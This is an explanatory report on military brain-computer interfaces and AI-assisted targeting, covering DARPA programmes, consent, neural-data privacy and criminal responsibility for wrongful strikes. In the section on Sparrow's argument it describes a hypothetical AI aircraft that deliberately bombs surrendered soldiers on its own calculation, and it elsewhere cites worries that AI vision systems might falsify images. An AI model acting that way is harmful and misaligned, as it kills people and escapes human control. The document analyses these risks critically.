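The first of these pilots was Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down. Surgeons in Pittsburgh had placed two grids of 96 electrodes each in her brain so that she could move a robotic arm. Researchers then connected the implants to a flight simulator for six sessions, adjusting the type of plane, the view and the sensitivity of the controls. When Scheuermann thought about looking up, the plane climbed. Kryger and colleagues, who published the results in 2017, judged success by watching whether she could carry out manoeuvres,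 hold a course and avoid crashing, so they had no score to compare with an ordinary pilot's.

In 2018 DARPA officials said that another paralysed volunteer had used his implant to direct three simulated aircraft at once and receive signals from them. This is a step towards controlling a drone swarm, though a person can direct a swarm without steering every drone. If onboard software handles the flying and the person only picks a destination, the result depends largely on the software, and a touchscreen might work as well as an implant.

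DARPA's memory programme began in November 2013 and aimed to help troops with brain injuries. Its researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment. Hampson and colleagues recorded eight patients' brain activity when they remembered a picture correctly, then stimulated their brains with a similar pattern during later tests. The patients' memory scores rose by about 35 per cent. In another study from the programme, Ezzyat and colleagues used a decoder to predict when 25 patients were about to forget a word, and stimulated their brains at those moments. Recall improved by 15 per cent.

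Both results were published in 2018 and come from short tests on hospital patients. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the gains may be smaller or absent in healthy soldiers. DARPA wrote in 2019 that surgical risk had limited its implants to volunteers with a clinical need.

Stimulation without surgery may be closer to ordinary military use. In 2020 the Air Force Research Laboratory started a programme to speed up pilot training by passing a mild current through the skin of the neck to a nerve that leads to the brain. Early results suggested that people initially retained about 20 per cent more of what they had learned, and 35 per cent more after 90 days. Such a device needs no decoder, because it only has to make the brain more receptive and does not read the person's intentions.

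### N3 and Firefox

DARPA announced its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme in March 2018. The agency wanted a headset that able-bodied troops could put on for a mission and take off afterwards, for example to control drones or run cyber defences. The device was to read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds, which would have rivalled the performance of an implant.

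Six teams received money in May 2019. Four of them (Carnegie Mellon University, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center and Teledyne) tried to work entirely from outside the body, using combinations of light, ultrasound, and electric and magnetic fields. The other two, Rice University and the research organisation Battelle, planned to put tiny particles or altered genes into the brain without surgery, so that neurons would respond better to an outside signal.

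The published results fell well short of the targets. Battelle said its particles could convert magnetic energy to electrical energy and back, and could activate neurons without contact. A Rice-led team genetically altered fruit flies, injected them with iron nanoparticles and used a magnetic field to change their posture, according to Rice University's *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second*. An army could hardly ask soldiers to accept genetic alteration and nanoparticle injections just to control drones faster.

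The Johns Hopkins team looked for a signal that light could detect. When neurons fire, brain tissue swells or shrinks by tens of nanometres, a distance several thousand times smaller than the width of a hair. In November 2024 the team reported that a laser and a special camera could record this movement. David Blodgett, who led the project, said a second challenge was to record the signal through a person's scalp and skull.

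Human trials were due in the last phase of N3. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* cites a final public update from 2023 that said a team had started tests on people. The article wrongly calls the programme secret, though DARPA had publicised it from the start. It is right that the record has a gap, as DARPA now marks N3 as complete but does not say on its programme page whether any team met the original targets.

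Some of the work continued. DARPA's *Proposer Day*, a notice for an industry meeting on 21 September 2026, says the agency has an optical system that can record neural signals from the outer layer of the human brain without surgery. If independent researchers confirm this, the system would answer Blodgett's second challenge.

The meeting was about Firefox, a planned 36-month programme to develop the optical method. According to DARPA, the current experimental models have a single sensor channel and produce more data than ordinary computers can process in time. Firefox is supposed to lead towards 100 channels, with a resolution of 0.05 millimetres, according to an August notice quoted by The Sociable. DARPA wants new light scanners and analogue computers, and told applicants that experience with neuroscience was optional. Firefox's stated goals cover only reading the brain, whereas N3 was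 also meant to write to it.

### China, other countries and the claim of field tests

China's government has made BCIs a national priority. In March 2025 its health-insurance authority added fees for implanting and removing BCIs to its pricing guidelines, Gielas reports, and that summer seven government bodies set a goal of major technical breakthroughs by 2027. In March 2026 regulators approved the sale of NEO, an implant that rests on the membrane around the brain and helps paralysed people grip. Its developers began at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

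Chinese researchers have also flown drones with scalp sensors. In 2025 a team from Tsinghua and Tianjin University described a decoder on a low-power chip that lets a person steer a drone in four ways. The decoder and its users adapted to each other over six hours, which made it about 20 per cent more accurate than a decoder that did not adapt. An army could use this work, but its publication in an open journal does not show that any army has done so.

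Evidence of Chinese military use is much weaker. Mantellassi and Madziwa say that military research institutions in both China and the United States have benefited from national brain-research programmes. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing "purported brain-control weaponry", but it published no description of such a weapon. A year earlier John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on members of its army to try to create biologically enhanced soldiers, but he gave no public evidence.

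Emanuel and colleagues found that many of their experts expected rivals to accept risky implants more readily than Americans would. The belief rested on anecdotes about individual scientists and nobody had verified it, so American planners have reason to be careful with such claims. Officials who make them should show their evidence, because fear of a rival's programme can justify a larger budget at home.

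Gielas also names Israel and Russia as developers of military BCIs. In 2021, a Russian newspaper reported that Vladimir Putin had approved a programme on brain implants. His spokesman would neither confirm nor deny the report. In 2020, a French military ethics committee approved research on soldier enhancement, including implants, within limits.

The introduction to Gielas's post makes the stronger claim that the United States and China are already field-testing BCIs, but the post describes no particular test. The Air Force's headphone study offers some support if "BCI" includes passive monitoring, but the best public example of a soldier commanding a machine with a BCI comes from Australia.

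In work published in 2023, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney gave Australian soldiers a headset that displayed flickering squares, each representing a command for a robot dog. Looking at a square produced a matching rhythm at the back of the brain, which sensors on the scalp detected. A soldier could choose one of nine commands in about two seconds, with up to 94 per cent accuracy. At 94 per cent, the formula above gives 2.66 bits per selection, or about 80 bits a minute, and a run of ten commands would succeed 54 per cent of the time.

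The Australian trial shows that a BCI can work outdoors and leave a soldier's hands free. The trial used scalp sensors and an unarmed robot, and the soldier had to keep looking at a flickering display. Simple equipment of this sort can accurately be called "field-tested", but the term is misleading if it suggests that troops are fighting with implants.

### Headsets and wristbands

Mixed-reality headsets are much closer to routine use, although the US Army's main attempt went badly. These headsets lay digital information over the wearer's view, so a soldier might see a route, a drone's video or the positions of friendly troops without looking down. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to 120,000 headsets, which it called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), from Microsoft in a deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

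In a 2022 field test, most soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain, nausea or other symptoms, according to the Pentagon's testing office. More than 80 per cent of those affected felt unwell within three hours. Soldiers also complained that the headset was heavy, that its field of view was narrow, and that an enemy could see light from the display at night. The Pentagon's inspector general had warned in April 2022 that the Army could waste the whole $21.9 billion if soldiers did not want to use the device.

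Congress then refused most of a $400 million request for more headsets and left $40 million to develop a better one. Microsoft produced a lighter version with a display that flips up, but in 2025 it handed the programme to the weapons maker Anduril. That September the Army hired Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to build competing prototypes of a successor. IVAS made soldiers sick even though it needed no surgery and came from one of the world's richest technology companies. A BCI headset would have to read the brain as well as overcome the same problems of weight, heat, batteries and comfort.

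A muscle-sensing wristband detects the electrical signals that make the hand move. These signals are much stronger than brain signals measured at the scalp, and they reflect a movement the person has chosen to make. A soldier could pinch two fingers to select a drone on a headset's map without speaking or letting go of a rifle.

Meta started selling a wristband of this kind with its smart glasses in September 2025. In a paper that year, its researchers reported that people wrote 20.9 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. The researchers had trained the decoder on data from thousands of other people, so new users did not have to train it first. Jude and colleagues' volunteer typed about 22 words a minute with an implant. For somebody with working hands, a wristband can therefore come close to the speed of one of the best implants without the risks of surgery.

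Meta and Anduril announced in May 2025 that they would develop military headsets together, so the wristband could plausibly reach the Army. Few results from soldiers are public so far. Sweat, cold, gloves or a loose strap could disturb the signal, and a soldier climbing a wall makes many hand movements that are not commands. Designers can require an unusual gesture for important commands, though this makes those commands somewhat slower to give.

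### The forecast for 2030

Emanuel and colleagues predicted that "specialized operators will be using neural implants" by 2030. They meant special forces, pilots, drone operators and intelligence staff. The Army published the study, but its second page carries a disclaimer that the findings are not official policy. The prediction came from a year of reading and discussion, plus a workshop with 50 experts, not from a funded plan to implant anyone.

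When the study was written, it was not yet known whether surgeons could remove an implant and leave the brain as it had been. Emanuel and colleagues expected this uncertainty to put people off, but thought elite units might accept the risk for a large enough advantage. According to DefenceTalk's summary of a study by the research institute RAND, which drew on a wargame and talks with military and medical experts, RAND judged that BCIs would probably be useful in future operations but expected strong cultural resistance among troops.

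Six years after the forecast, Mantellassi and Madziwa judged that military use was "still in its very early stages" and that much of the research was confined to laboratories in a few countries. The public record fits their judgement much better than it fits the forecast. Implants have improved quickly, but the progress has been for paralysed patients, who regain lost abilities. A healthy drone operator would take the same surgical risk to replace a joystick that already works.

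DARPA's plans also make it look very unlikely that a group of healthy American operators will be working through implants by 2030. The agency has recently focused on avoiding surgery, and if its 36-month Firefox programme starts in early 2027, it will end in early 2030 with components for a future headset. A secret programme could be further ahead, and an injured soldier may well receive a medical implant and return to duty before 2030.

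## Consent, privacy and blame for soldiers with neural interfaces

To have healthy soldiers use brain-computer interfaces, an armed force would need either their consent or the legal power to order them to. It would also have to decide who may see the soldiers' brain signals, and whom to blame when a machine acts on a thought the user never meant as a command. Existing law covers these issues only in part, mostly through rules written for drugs, medical records and ordinary weapons.

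### Whether a soldier can refuse

A drone operator who turns down an implant may lose a promotion or a place in an elite unit, even if nobody orders him to accept it. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) calls pressure from comrades and superiors "implicit coercion". Soldiers with a device might see a colleague without one as a hindrance or even a danger. The committee also wants soldiers who do the same job to receive the same augmentation in most cases, which may hold a unit together but makes it harder for one soldier to refuse.

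The committee normally requires consent but lets commanders override it in situations defined beforehand. French forces already make vaccinations and malaria pills compulsory. They let individuals decide whether to take stimulants such as slow-release caffeine, and 37 per cent of the air force pilots in France's 2011 Libya campaign took none, despite flying at night. Compulsory vaccination is a poor precedent for an implant because a vaccine prevents a disease, whereas an implant would expose a healthy operator to the risks of surgery.

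James Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, told Sternstein that, in his personal view, soldiers should give "ongoing, active informed consent" and be free to opt out without penalty. The military could keep refusal from affecting promotions by not telling promotion boards who had refused, but a soldier's own unit would know.

American law protects soldiers best while a device is experimental. The Pentagon may not fund research on human experimental subjects without their informed consent in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §980*. The defence secretary can make an exception for a project to develop a medical product the forces need, if it may directly benefit the participant. That exception would be hard to apply to a healthy pilot whose only benefit was faster control of a drone.

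A second law deals with experimental drugs in military operations. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the Pentagon give troops unproven protection against nerve gas and botulism without their consent. In October 1998, Congress moved this power from the FDA commissioner to the president alone, as the FDA later recorded. To waive consent, the president must determine in writing that obtaining it "is not in the interests of national security", according to the current text on FindLaw. Under an executive order published by govinfo, a waiver lasts no more than a year, and the Pentagon must notify Congress and publish a notice.

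That law covers drugs but not devices. A neighbouring section covers products the FDA has authorised for emergency use, which can include devices. Under that section too, only the president may remove a soldier's option to refuse, according to CounselStack's *Emergency use products*.

None of these laws would require consent once the FDA had fully approved an implant and the Army issued it as ordinary equipment. A soldier who refused might have to challenge the order at his court-martial. A military judge could well reject an order to undergo brain surgery, but would probably uphold an order to wear headphones with scalp sensors.

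### Removal and care after service

A soldier who accepts an implant may need care for it long after leaving the forces. The French committee wants designers to seek reversibility in every case, though it admits nobody can guarantee it. It also calls for a record of each procedure, long-term medical follow-up, and a ban on anything that would jeopardise a soldier's return to civilian life. It gives the hypothetical example of a soldier whose artificial arm is also a weapon and cannot be removed.

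A more likely problem is that an implant's maker stops supporting it. Second Sight, an American company, sold implants that gave blind people limited vision. When it ran short of money in 2020, it left more than 350 users with devices that nobody would upgrade or reliably repair. A military implant could be even harder to maintain, because a civilian hospital might not have access to secret software.

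Giordano says troops should know in advance whether care will continue if something goes wrong. A promise of continued care would have to hold however a soldier left the service. American veterans' health care normally excludes people with a dishonourable discharge, so an operator convicted over an unlawful strike could lose care for the neural interface involved in it.

### Who may see the brain data

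The Air Force's study of headphones with brain sensors shows how much even a simple device might disclose about its wearer. Marine Corps Times reported that scalp recordings can reveal epilepsy, mild cognitive impairment and a range of emotions. Neurable, which makes the headphones, says it filters out data it does not need and encrypts the rest, and the Air Force laboratory removes names during experiments. But researchers can already narrow down a person's identity from laboratory recordings. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, warns that better AI may make stolen recordings far more revealing.

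American privacy law leaves large gaps for soldiers' neural data. HIPAA, the main health-privacy law, covers doctors and hospitals but not most makers of apps and wearable devices. It also lets military doctors give commanders information that a mission requires. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protect neural data in their consumer-privacy laws, but these laws regulate businesses, not the Pentagon. If the Air Force issued a headset as equipment, the headset's recordings might not count as medical records, and a commander's access to them would depend mainly on department policy.

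The Pentagon already has a model for such a policy. Its rules normally keep a soldier's mental-health treatment from commanders, except in cases of danger, such as violence or harm to the mission. Under a similar rule for headsets, a commander could learn that an operator needed rest without receiving the recording. This would also reduce the risk of discrimination. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the same foundation, fears that superiors might penalise soldiers whose brains do not respond to attention training.

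Sleeping on guard duty is a crime under American military law, and doctors routinely use brain recordings to tell sleep from wakefulness. A brain-recording headset issued to protect a tired sentry could therefore provide the evidence to convict him. If soldiers expect that, many will wear the headset incorrectly or leave it off.

The same data could help the accused at a trial over an unlawful killing. Gielas suggests that records of stress and mental workload could help investigators distinguish a genuine mistake from deliberate misconduct. If the records showed that an operator was exhausted when he approved a strike, investigators might look at the officer who set his hours. But stress levels don't establish intent, because a calm person can also make an honest mistake.

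American courts have been wary of machines meant to detect what a person was thinking. Courts-martial exclude lie-detector results, a rule that the Supreme Court upheld in 1998. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie-detection test based on brain scans, partly because nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. It is unclear whether a soldier could block the use of recordings of his own brain activity. The right against self-incrimination protects what people communicate but not physical evidence such as blood, and a brain recording has features of both.

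The benefit seems to justify recording the minutes around a weapon's use, but not a soldier's whole day. The device could overwrite older data, as cockpit recorders do. Only investigators should be able to open a recording, and the defence should receive the same copy as the prosecution.

### An operator considers an attack and the drone fires

Suppose an operator with a neural implant is flying an armed drone over a lorry at the edge of a town. While she is considering an attack, the decoder classifies her brain activity as an intention to fire, and the drone launches a missile. It kills the lorry's driver, who was transporting vegetables. The operator says she had not yet decided whether to fire.

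| What happened | Consequence for the operator | Others who may be at fault | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chose to fire | The same as if she had pulled a trigger: her guilt depends on what she knew about the lorry | Whoever ordered the attack | Radio messages, target file, weapon settings |
| The decoder mistook a thought for a command | She did not intend the attack, but may have been reckless if she knew the decoder did this | Engineers, testers, the commander who put it into use | Raw brain signals and the exact version of the decoder |
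| The device broke down | Usually no guilt, unless she ignored a warning | The manufacturer, maintenance staff | Electrode tests, fault codes, time stamps |
| An enemy sent a false signal | Usually no guilt | The enemy, and officials who neglected security | Network logs, digital signatures on commands |

The decoder's own log cannot distinguish a deliberate shot from a misread thought, because it would contain the command "fire" in both cases. Suppose operators decide to fire d = 10 times in a month, and the decoder detects a share h = 0.95 of those decisions. They also consider firing c = 500 times without deciding to, and the decoder mistakes a share f = 0.01 of those thoughts for commands. These numbers are invented. The share of shots that an operator intended is

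dh / (dh + cf) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 5) = 66%.

Suppose a decoder mistook only one passing thought in 100 for a command to fire. When it recorded such a command, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the operator never meant to fire, so no court should convict her on the decoder's log alone. If it mistook one thought in 1,000, the chance that she did mean to fire would rise to 95 per cent.

Investigators could learn more by running the raw signals through the same version of the decoder. A score that barely passed the threshold for firing would support her account. They might also check the signals from just after the launch for the brain's response to a machine's mistake. But she could show much the same response if she had meant to fire and then noticed the vegetables.

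Even a decoder that correctly detected an intention might act on it too soon. In a 2016 experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, a computer used scalp signals to predict when people were about to move, then showed them a stop signal. They could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. A weapon that fired in response to those scalp signals could take away the operator's last chance to stop. Gielas notes that legal scholars have asked who is responsible if a device reacts to brain activity the soldier is unaware of.

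Enemy interference would be the hardest explanation to test. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that researchers have shown how attackers might feed false signals into a brain-computer interface and cause unwanted movements. An intruder who can forge a command may also be able to alter the device's log, so the device should send a copy of the log to a separate recorder that nobody can edit. The operator's superiors would also have a motive to blame a hacker, since this could clear everyone on their own side. Someone outside the unit should therefore keep the records.

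These causes can overlap. An electrode that has slipped gives a weaker signal, which makes a decoder error more likely, and a commander may have known about both problems. Blame would then have to be divided under the general law of responsibility. Requiring the operator to press a physical trigger before the missile leaves the drone would prevent many of these disputes, but it would delay the launch by about a second.

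### Devices that influence the user's judgement

A two-way device could also alter the operator's judgement before she makes a decision. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski describes a device that uses AI to detect anxiety or mental overload and then stimulates the brain to correct it. He accepts that it could not implant a goal, but worries that it would work without the operator's awareness, like autocorrect changing a word before the writer notices. Some patients with deep-brain stimulation have reported feeling "like a machine".

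Such a device might detect the operator's anxiety as she looks at the lorry, and calm her. But her anxiety may have come from a doubt that would have made her wait. A device that supplies vision could mislead her more directly. Giordano told Sternstein that the AI in a new artificial-eyesight system, partly funded by a Pentagon-backed consortium, might falsify images or leave out part of a scene. A soldier who fired because the system had left out a child would have made an honest judgment based on false evidence.

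One reply is that armies already shape judgement with training, drugs and displays. Drill teaches soldiers to act without thinking for long, and a red box on a screen draws the eye to a particular vehicle. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot who had taken amphetamines supplied by the Air Force bombed Canadian troops on exercise near Kandahar, killing four. His lawyers blamed the pills, but the Air Force did not accept this and reprimanded and fined him.

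The reply is right that an outside influence does not automatically excuse a soldier. Kamienski answers that people usually feel the effects of caffeine and other stimulants, but they can misjudge those effects. Baranski and Pigeau found in 1997 that modafinil, which keeps people awake, made sleep-deprived volunteers overconfident.

A better reason to treat the implant differently is that it could respond to what the operator is looking at. A pill can't respond to a particular target, and investigators can examine a display afterwards. An army could test for this by giving operators the same practice cases with the stimulation on and off, without telling them which was which. If they approved more attacks with it on, the device would be influencing the decision to fire.

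### Comparing the proposed rules

The French opinion would forbid such a device, because it rules out any cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will when firing. It also bans augmentations whose side effects nobody has studied, even for soldiers who consent. The armed forces ministry published the opinion in December 2020, according to IRSEM (2021), the ministry's research institute. The Independent reported that Florence Parly, then the minister, said invasive modifications were not part of current plans and that the opinion was "not set in stone".

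The opinion's main weakness is that it covers only substances and devices that cross "the body barrier". It would not cover a headset that read brain signals through the scalp, even if the wearer used it to fire missiles.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with Germany's defence planning office, looks 30 years ahead. It is intended to support further research and is not official policy. Drone Wars UK's *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021), a critical summary by a campaign group, objects that the study treats humans as the "weakest link" in modern warfare. A soldier could not rely on the ministry's study to refuse a device, though a planner could use it to decide what to investigate.

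In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes as non-binding. A summary by three national commissions for UNESCO says the text forbids explicit and implicit coercion and makes any use at work strictly voluntary. Employers may not collect neural data outside working hours, or share it outside the business without the worker's approval. States should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancements, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*.

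If these rules applied to an army, they would rule out the French exceptions to consent. But the commissions' summary lists no provision for armed forces, and a government could argue that soldiers are not ordinary employees. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, so the recommendation is unlikely to influence the Pentagon much.

Legal review of new weapons has more force, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges member states to carry it out. The French committee calls an implant that controls an armed drone a "method of warfare", which would bring it under this rule. The protocol does not bind the United States, but American policy requires similar reviews. Reviewers would ask whether the operator could use the drone lawfully, but not normally whether she had agreed to the implant or who could read her data. Retraining could also change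 how the decoder behaves in the months after lawyers approve it.

Gielas considers a narrower treaty modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned one class of weapon but not other military lasers. States could ban invasive military devices, or ban any brain-computer interface from directly controlling a weapon. Such a ban would be easier to agree on before armies depend on the technology, although its effects are harder to foresee at that stage.

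A ban on all military brain-computer interfaces could harm patients. The Pentagon has put $2.3 million into trials of an implant that turns attempted speech into sound for people paralysed by the nerve disease ALS. A narrower ban on invasive devices might still prevent an injured soldier from returning to duty with a medical implant, while allowing armies to connect non-invasive headsets to missiles.

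A ban on direct weapon control looks better because it would cover headsets as well as implants, and would let patients keep brain-controlled wheelchairs, artificial arms and speech devices. But it would be difficult to verify, because a software change might let an implant that steers a wheelchair steer a missile. It also would not cover a device that calms an operator while she fires a weapon by hand.

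Gielas also proposes boards to certify devices that are shown to reduce harm to civilians and improve compliance with the law of war. No such board exists for military brain-computer interfaces. Governments could reward certified products with faster approval or easier exports, but this would give manufacturers a strong reason to press for lenient tests. A board could at least require manufacturers to measure how often a decoder treats a passing thought as a command, and to repeat the test after each major software change.

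## The legal responsibility of officers, operators and contractors

Suppose targeting software labels a lorry at the edge of a town as a missile launcher. An officer approves a strike after 20 seconds, without opening a drone picture from ten minutes earlier that shows men unloading vegetables. The strike kills the driver and a family in the next house. The attack was unlawful, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target and the officer could easily have opened the picture. A state is responsible for its forces' unlawful attacks even if nobody meant to break the law. But the people involved may not have committed a crime, because criminal courts usually look for a guilty state of mind.

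### The operator

The officer believed he was attacking a launcher. To convict him of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to attack them or, under some laws, that he knowingly risked doing so. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this requirement excludes recklessness, in which a person foresees the harm and accepts the risk, and that the court applied this reading in the case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so the result could depend on the court.

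Even recklessness would often be hard to prove. According to a summary by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, its researcher Marta Bo concluded in a 2021 article that most cases of people working with targeting machines would not meet this lower standard, because the machine changes what the operator perceives. An officer who fully trusted a score of 0.82 may never have considered that the lorry might belong to a farmer. Automation bias can therefore work almost like a defence. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) likewise finds that the guilty mind may be missing both when an algorithm acts alone and when a person merely relies on one.

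The United States has not joined the ICC, and if anyone tried the officer, it would insist on doing so itself. American military law covers more kinds of carelessness than the Rome Statute does. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a soldier of involuntary manslaughter for a death caused by serious negligence. Dereliction of duty requires only ordinary neglect. If the unit's rules required the officer to check the latest picture, he could be guilty of dereliction for not checking, though the maximum sentence for neglect is normally a few months in custody.

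Such charges are rare after mistakes in combat. The military disciplined 16 people for the attack on the Kunduz hospital but court-martialled none of them. The Pentagon punished nobody for a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which the crew and analysts mistook an aid worker's water containers for explosives and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An operator's own superiors usually decide whether to bring lesser charges such as dereliction, and those superiors may have told him to work faster.

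The officer could not claim that he was obeying the software, because it gives recommendations, not orders. Suppose, though, that his colonel had ordered staff to approve every target with a score above 0.8. In an American court-martial, obedience to an order is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when his platoon killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. A court-martial convicted him of murder, because a person of ordinary sense would have known that killing unarmed captives was a crime.

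An order to trust a score is not so obviously unlawful. A junior officer might reasonably assume that engineers had tested the software and chosen 0.8 for good reasons. But if he opens the picture and sees vegetables, he must refuse to fire, whatever the colonel has said. The duty to refuse therefore protects civilians better from an atrocity than from a bad procedure. Refusal is also risky, since an officer who wrongly judges an order unlawful can face a court-martial for disobedience.

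The law is less settled if the operator only supervises a weapon that chooses its own targets. In a second article, which the Asser Institute describes, Bo considers a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. An operator who sees this and does nothing has not ordered the attack. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that people can apparently commit a crime by inaction only if the law defines the crime by its result. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so the operator might be guilty under it. The Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack, so the ICC would be less likely to convict the operator for the same inaction. If the operator used a neural implant, a court might first have to decide whether they had given a command at all.

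### The legal adviser

Military lawyers review many strikes before the commander approves them. The lawyer advises the commander but does not authorise the strike, and would normally be an accomplice only if they knowingly helped an unlawful attack go ahead. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German judges and justice officials of war crimes, but they knew the purpose of their legal work.

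The lawyer in the lorry case may have read a one-page summary, written by a language model, that left out an analyst's doubts about the target. Failing to ask for the full file might be careless enough to justify discipline or a charge of dereliction, but it would not be a war crime.

### The commander

A commander can be guilty of a crime she did not order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) includes Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I among the rules for military AI. These articles deal with superiors who fail to act and with commanders' duties towards their troops. International courts have developed these duties into the doctrine of command responsibility, which has three elements.

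The commander must have had effective control over the person who committed the crime, meaning the real power to prevent or punish it. A colonel usually has that control over her staff officers, but she has much less control over an engineer whose employer can move him to another project.

The commander must also have known of the crime or had enough warning of it. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I is more lenient, because it requires that she had information from which she should have concluded that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach.

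Finally, she must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent the crime, punish it or report it to investigators. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had killed and raped civilians in a neighbouring country. The appeals judges found, among other things, that the trial court had misjudged what he could realistically have done from a distance.

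The doctrine would apply as usual if the colonel's officers had been deliberately bombing farm lorries. In our example the officer was careless but committed no war crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the colonel to answer for. If a drone had chosen the lorry on its own, there might be no subordinate either. A machine cannot have criminal intent, and a commander can switch it off but cannot punish it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that hours or days may pass between a commander's authorisation and an autonomous attack, which lets the commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. It argues that command responsibility makes this problem worse.

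She may still be guilty because of her own decision. If she knew that a drone could not tell buses from tanks and sent it to a road with both, she could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack, just as if she had shelled the road. Investigators should therefore start with what she knew when she chose the system, the place and the time allowed for review.

The American military code contains no separate offence of command responsibility. Congress wrote one into the law on military commissions, but those courts try only foreign enemies. An American colonel would more likely be charged with dereliction of duty.

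### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). He used it for machines whose behavior their makers cannot foresee, so nobody has enough control over them to be fairly blamed for what they do. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to war and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

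Sparrow starts from the premise that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death in a war, particularly a civilian's. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their relatives can never learn who killed them or why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents, but he objects to a weapon that would typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

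He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers built the machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that it could choose badly.
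- The officer who sent it could not control or predict this choice, so punishing her would be unfair.
- The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless.

Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's conclusion that we could insist on blaming officers, but only by sometimes holding them entirely responsible for actions "over which they had no control".

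Sparrow also doubted that human approval would be a lasting solution. He expected armies to drop it because waiting for a person would put them at a disadvantage as combat sped up. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine suggests he was right about this pressure.

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that acts for reasons of its own. The software that labelled the lorry has no such reasons. People chose its training pictures and the score at which it lists a target, and they gave an officer 20 seconds to review the result. Sparrow says that the less autonomous a machine is, the easier it is to hold people responsible for what it does. With the systems that armies mostly use now, responsibility is hard to assign mainly because many people each had a little control.

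Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the chain of command can handle responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between the people who set limits on a weapon's use and those who deploy it. This division is sensible for discipline and promotion, but it may be less useful in a criminal court, where each person's share of the blame might be too small for a conviction.

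*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects more fundamentally that the argument relies on an incoherent idea of the machine. It says that the machine should bear responsibility for its decisions if it really makes them, and that otherwise the people behind it should. But victims' relatives who want an explanation would gain little from being told that a computer was responsible.

### Whether the commander was reckless

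A more practical reply is that a commander who uses a system with a known error rate has accepted the errors. Suppose she orders n strikes and a share e of the targets is wrong. The chance that at least one strike hits a wrong target is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose e is 0.01, an invented error rate, and n is 340, roughly the daily number of targets that the Pentagon says Maven helped to strike in Iran. The chance of hitting at least one wrong target that day is then 97 per cent. A commander who knew these figures could be almost certain that her forces would hit a wrong target, without knowing which one.

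Being sure that software will make some mistakes can't alone make a commander guilty, because commanders who rely on human analysts can also be sure of some mistakes over a long campaign. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when human soldiers make honest mistakes. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies that people and software now produce targeting errors together, so nobody can cleanly compare the two. She also sees no reason to accept the existing gap as inevitable.

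Heller's point is right about error rates alone, but recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, so a court should also ask what the commander could have done to reduce that risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a day, strong reviewers stopped 60 more wrong attacks than weak reviewers did. If a colonel knew this and kept the weak review just to attack more targets, those 60 avoidable errors would be good evidence of recklessness.

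A rule that judged a commander only on what she knew would reward her for never asking how often the software was wrong. "Should have known" is a better standard, at least when she has time to ask. It would require her to read the test results before a planned campaign, but not while missiles were approaching her ship.

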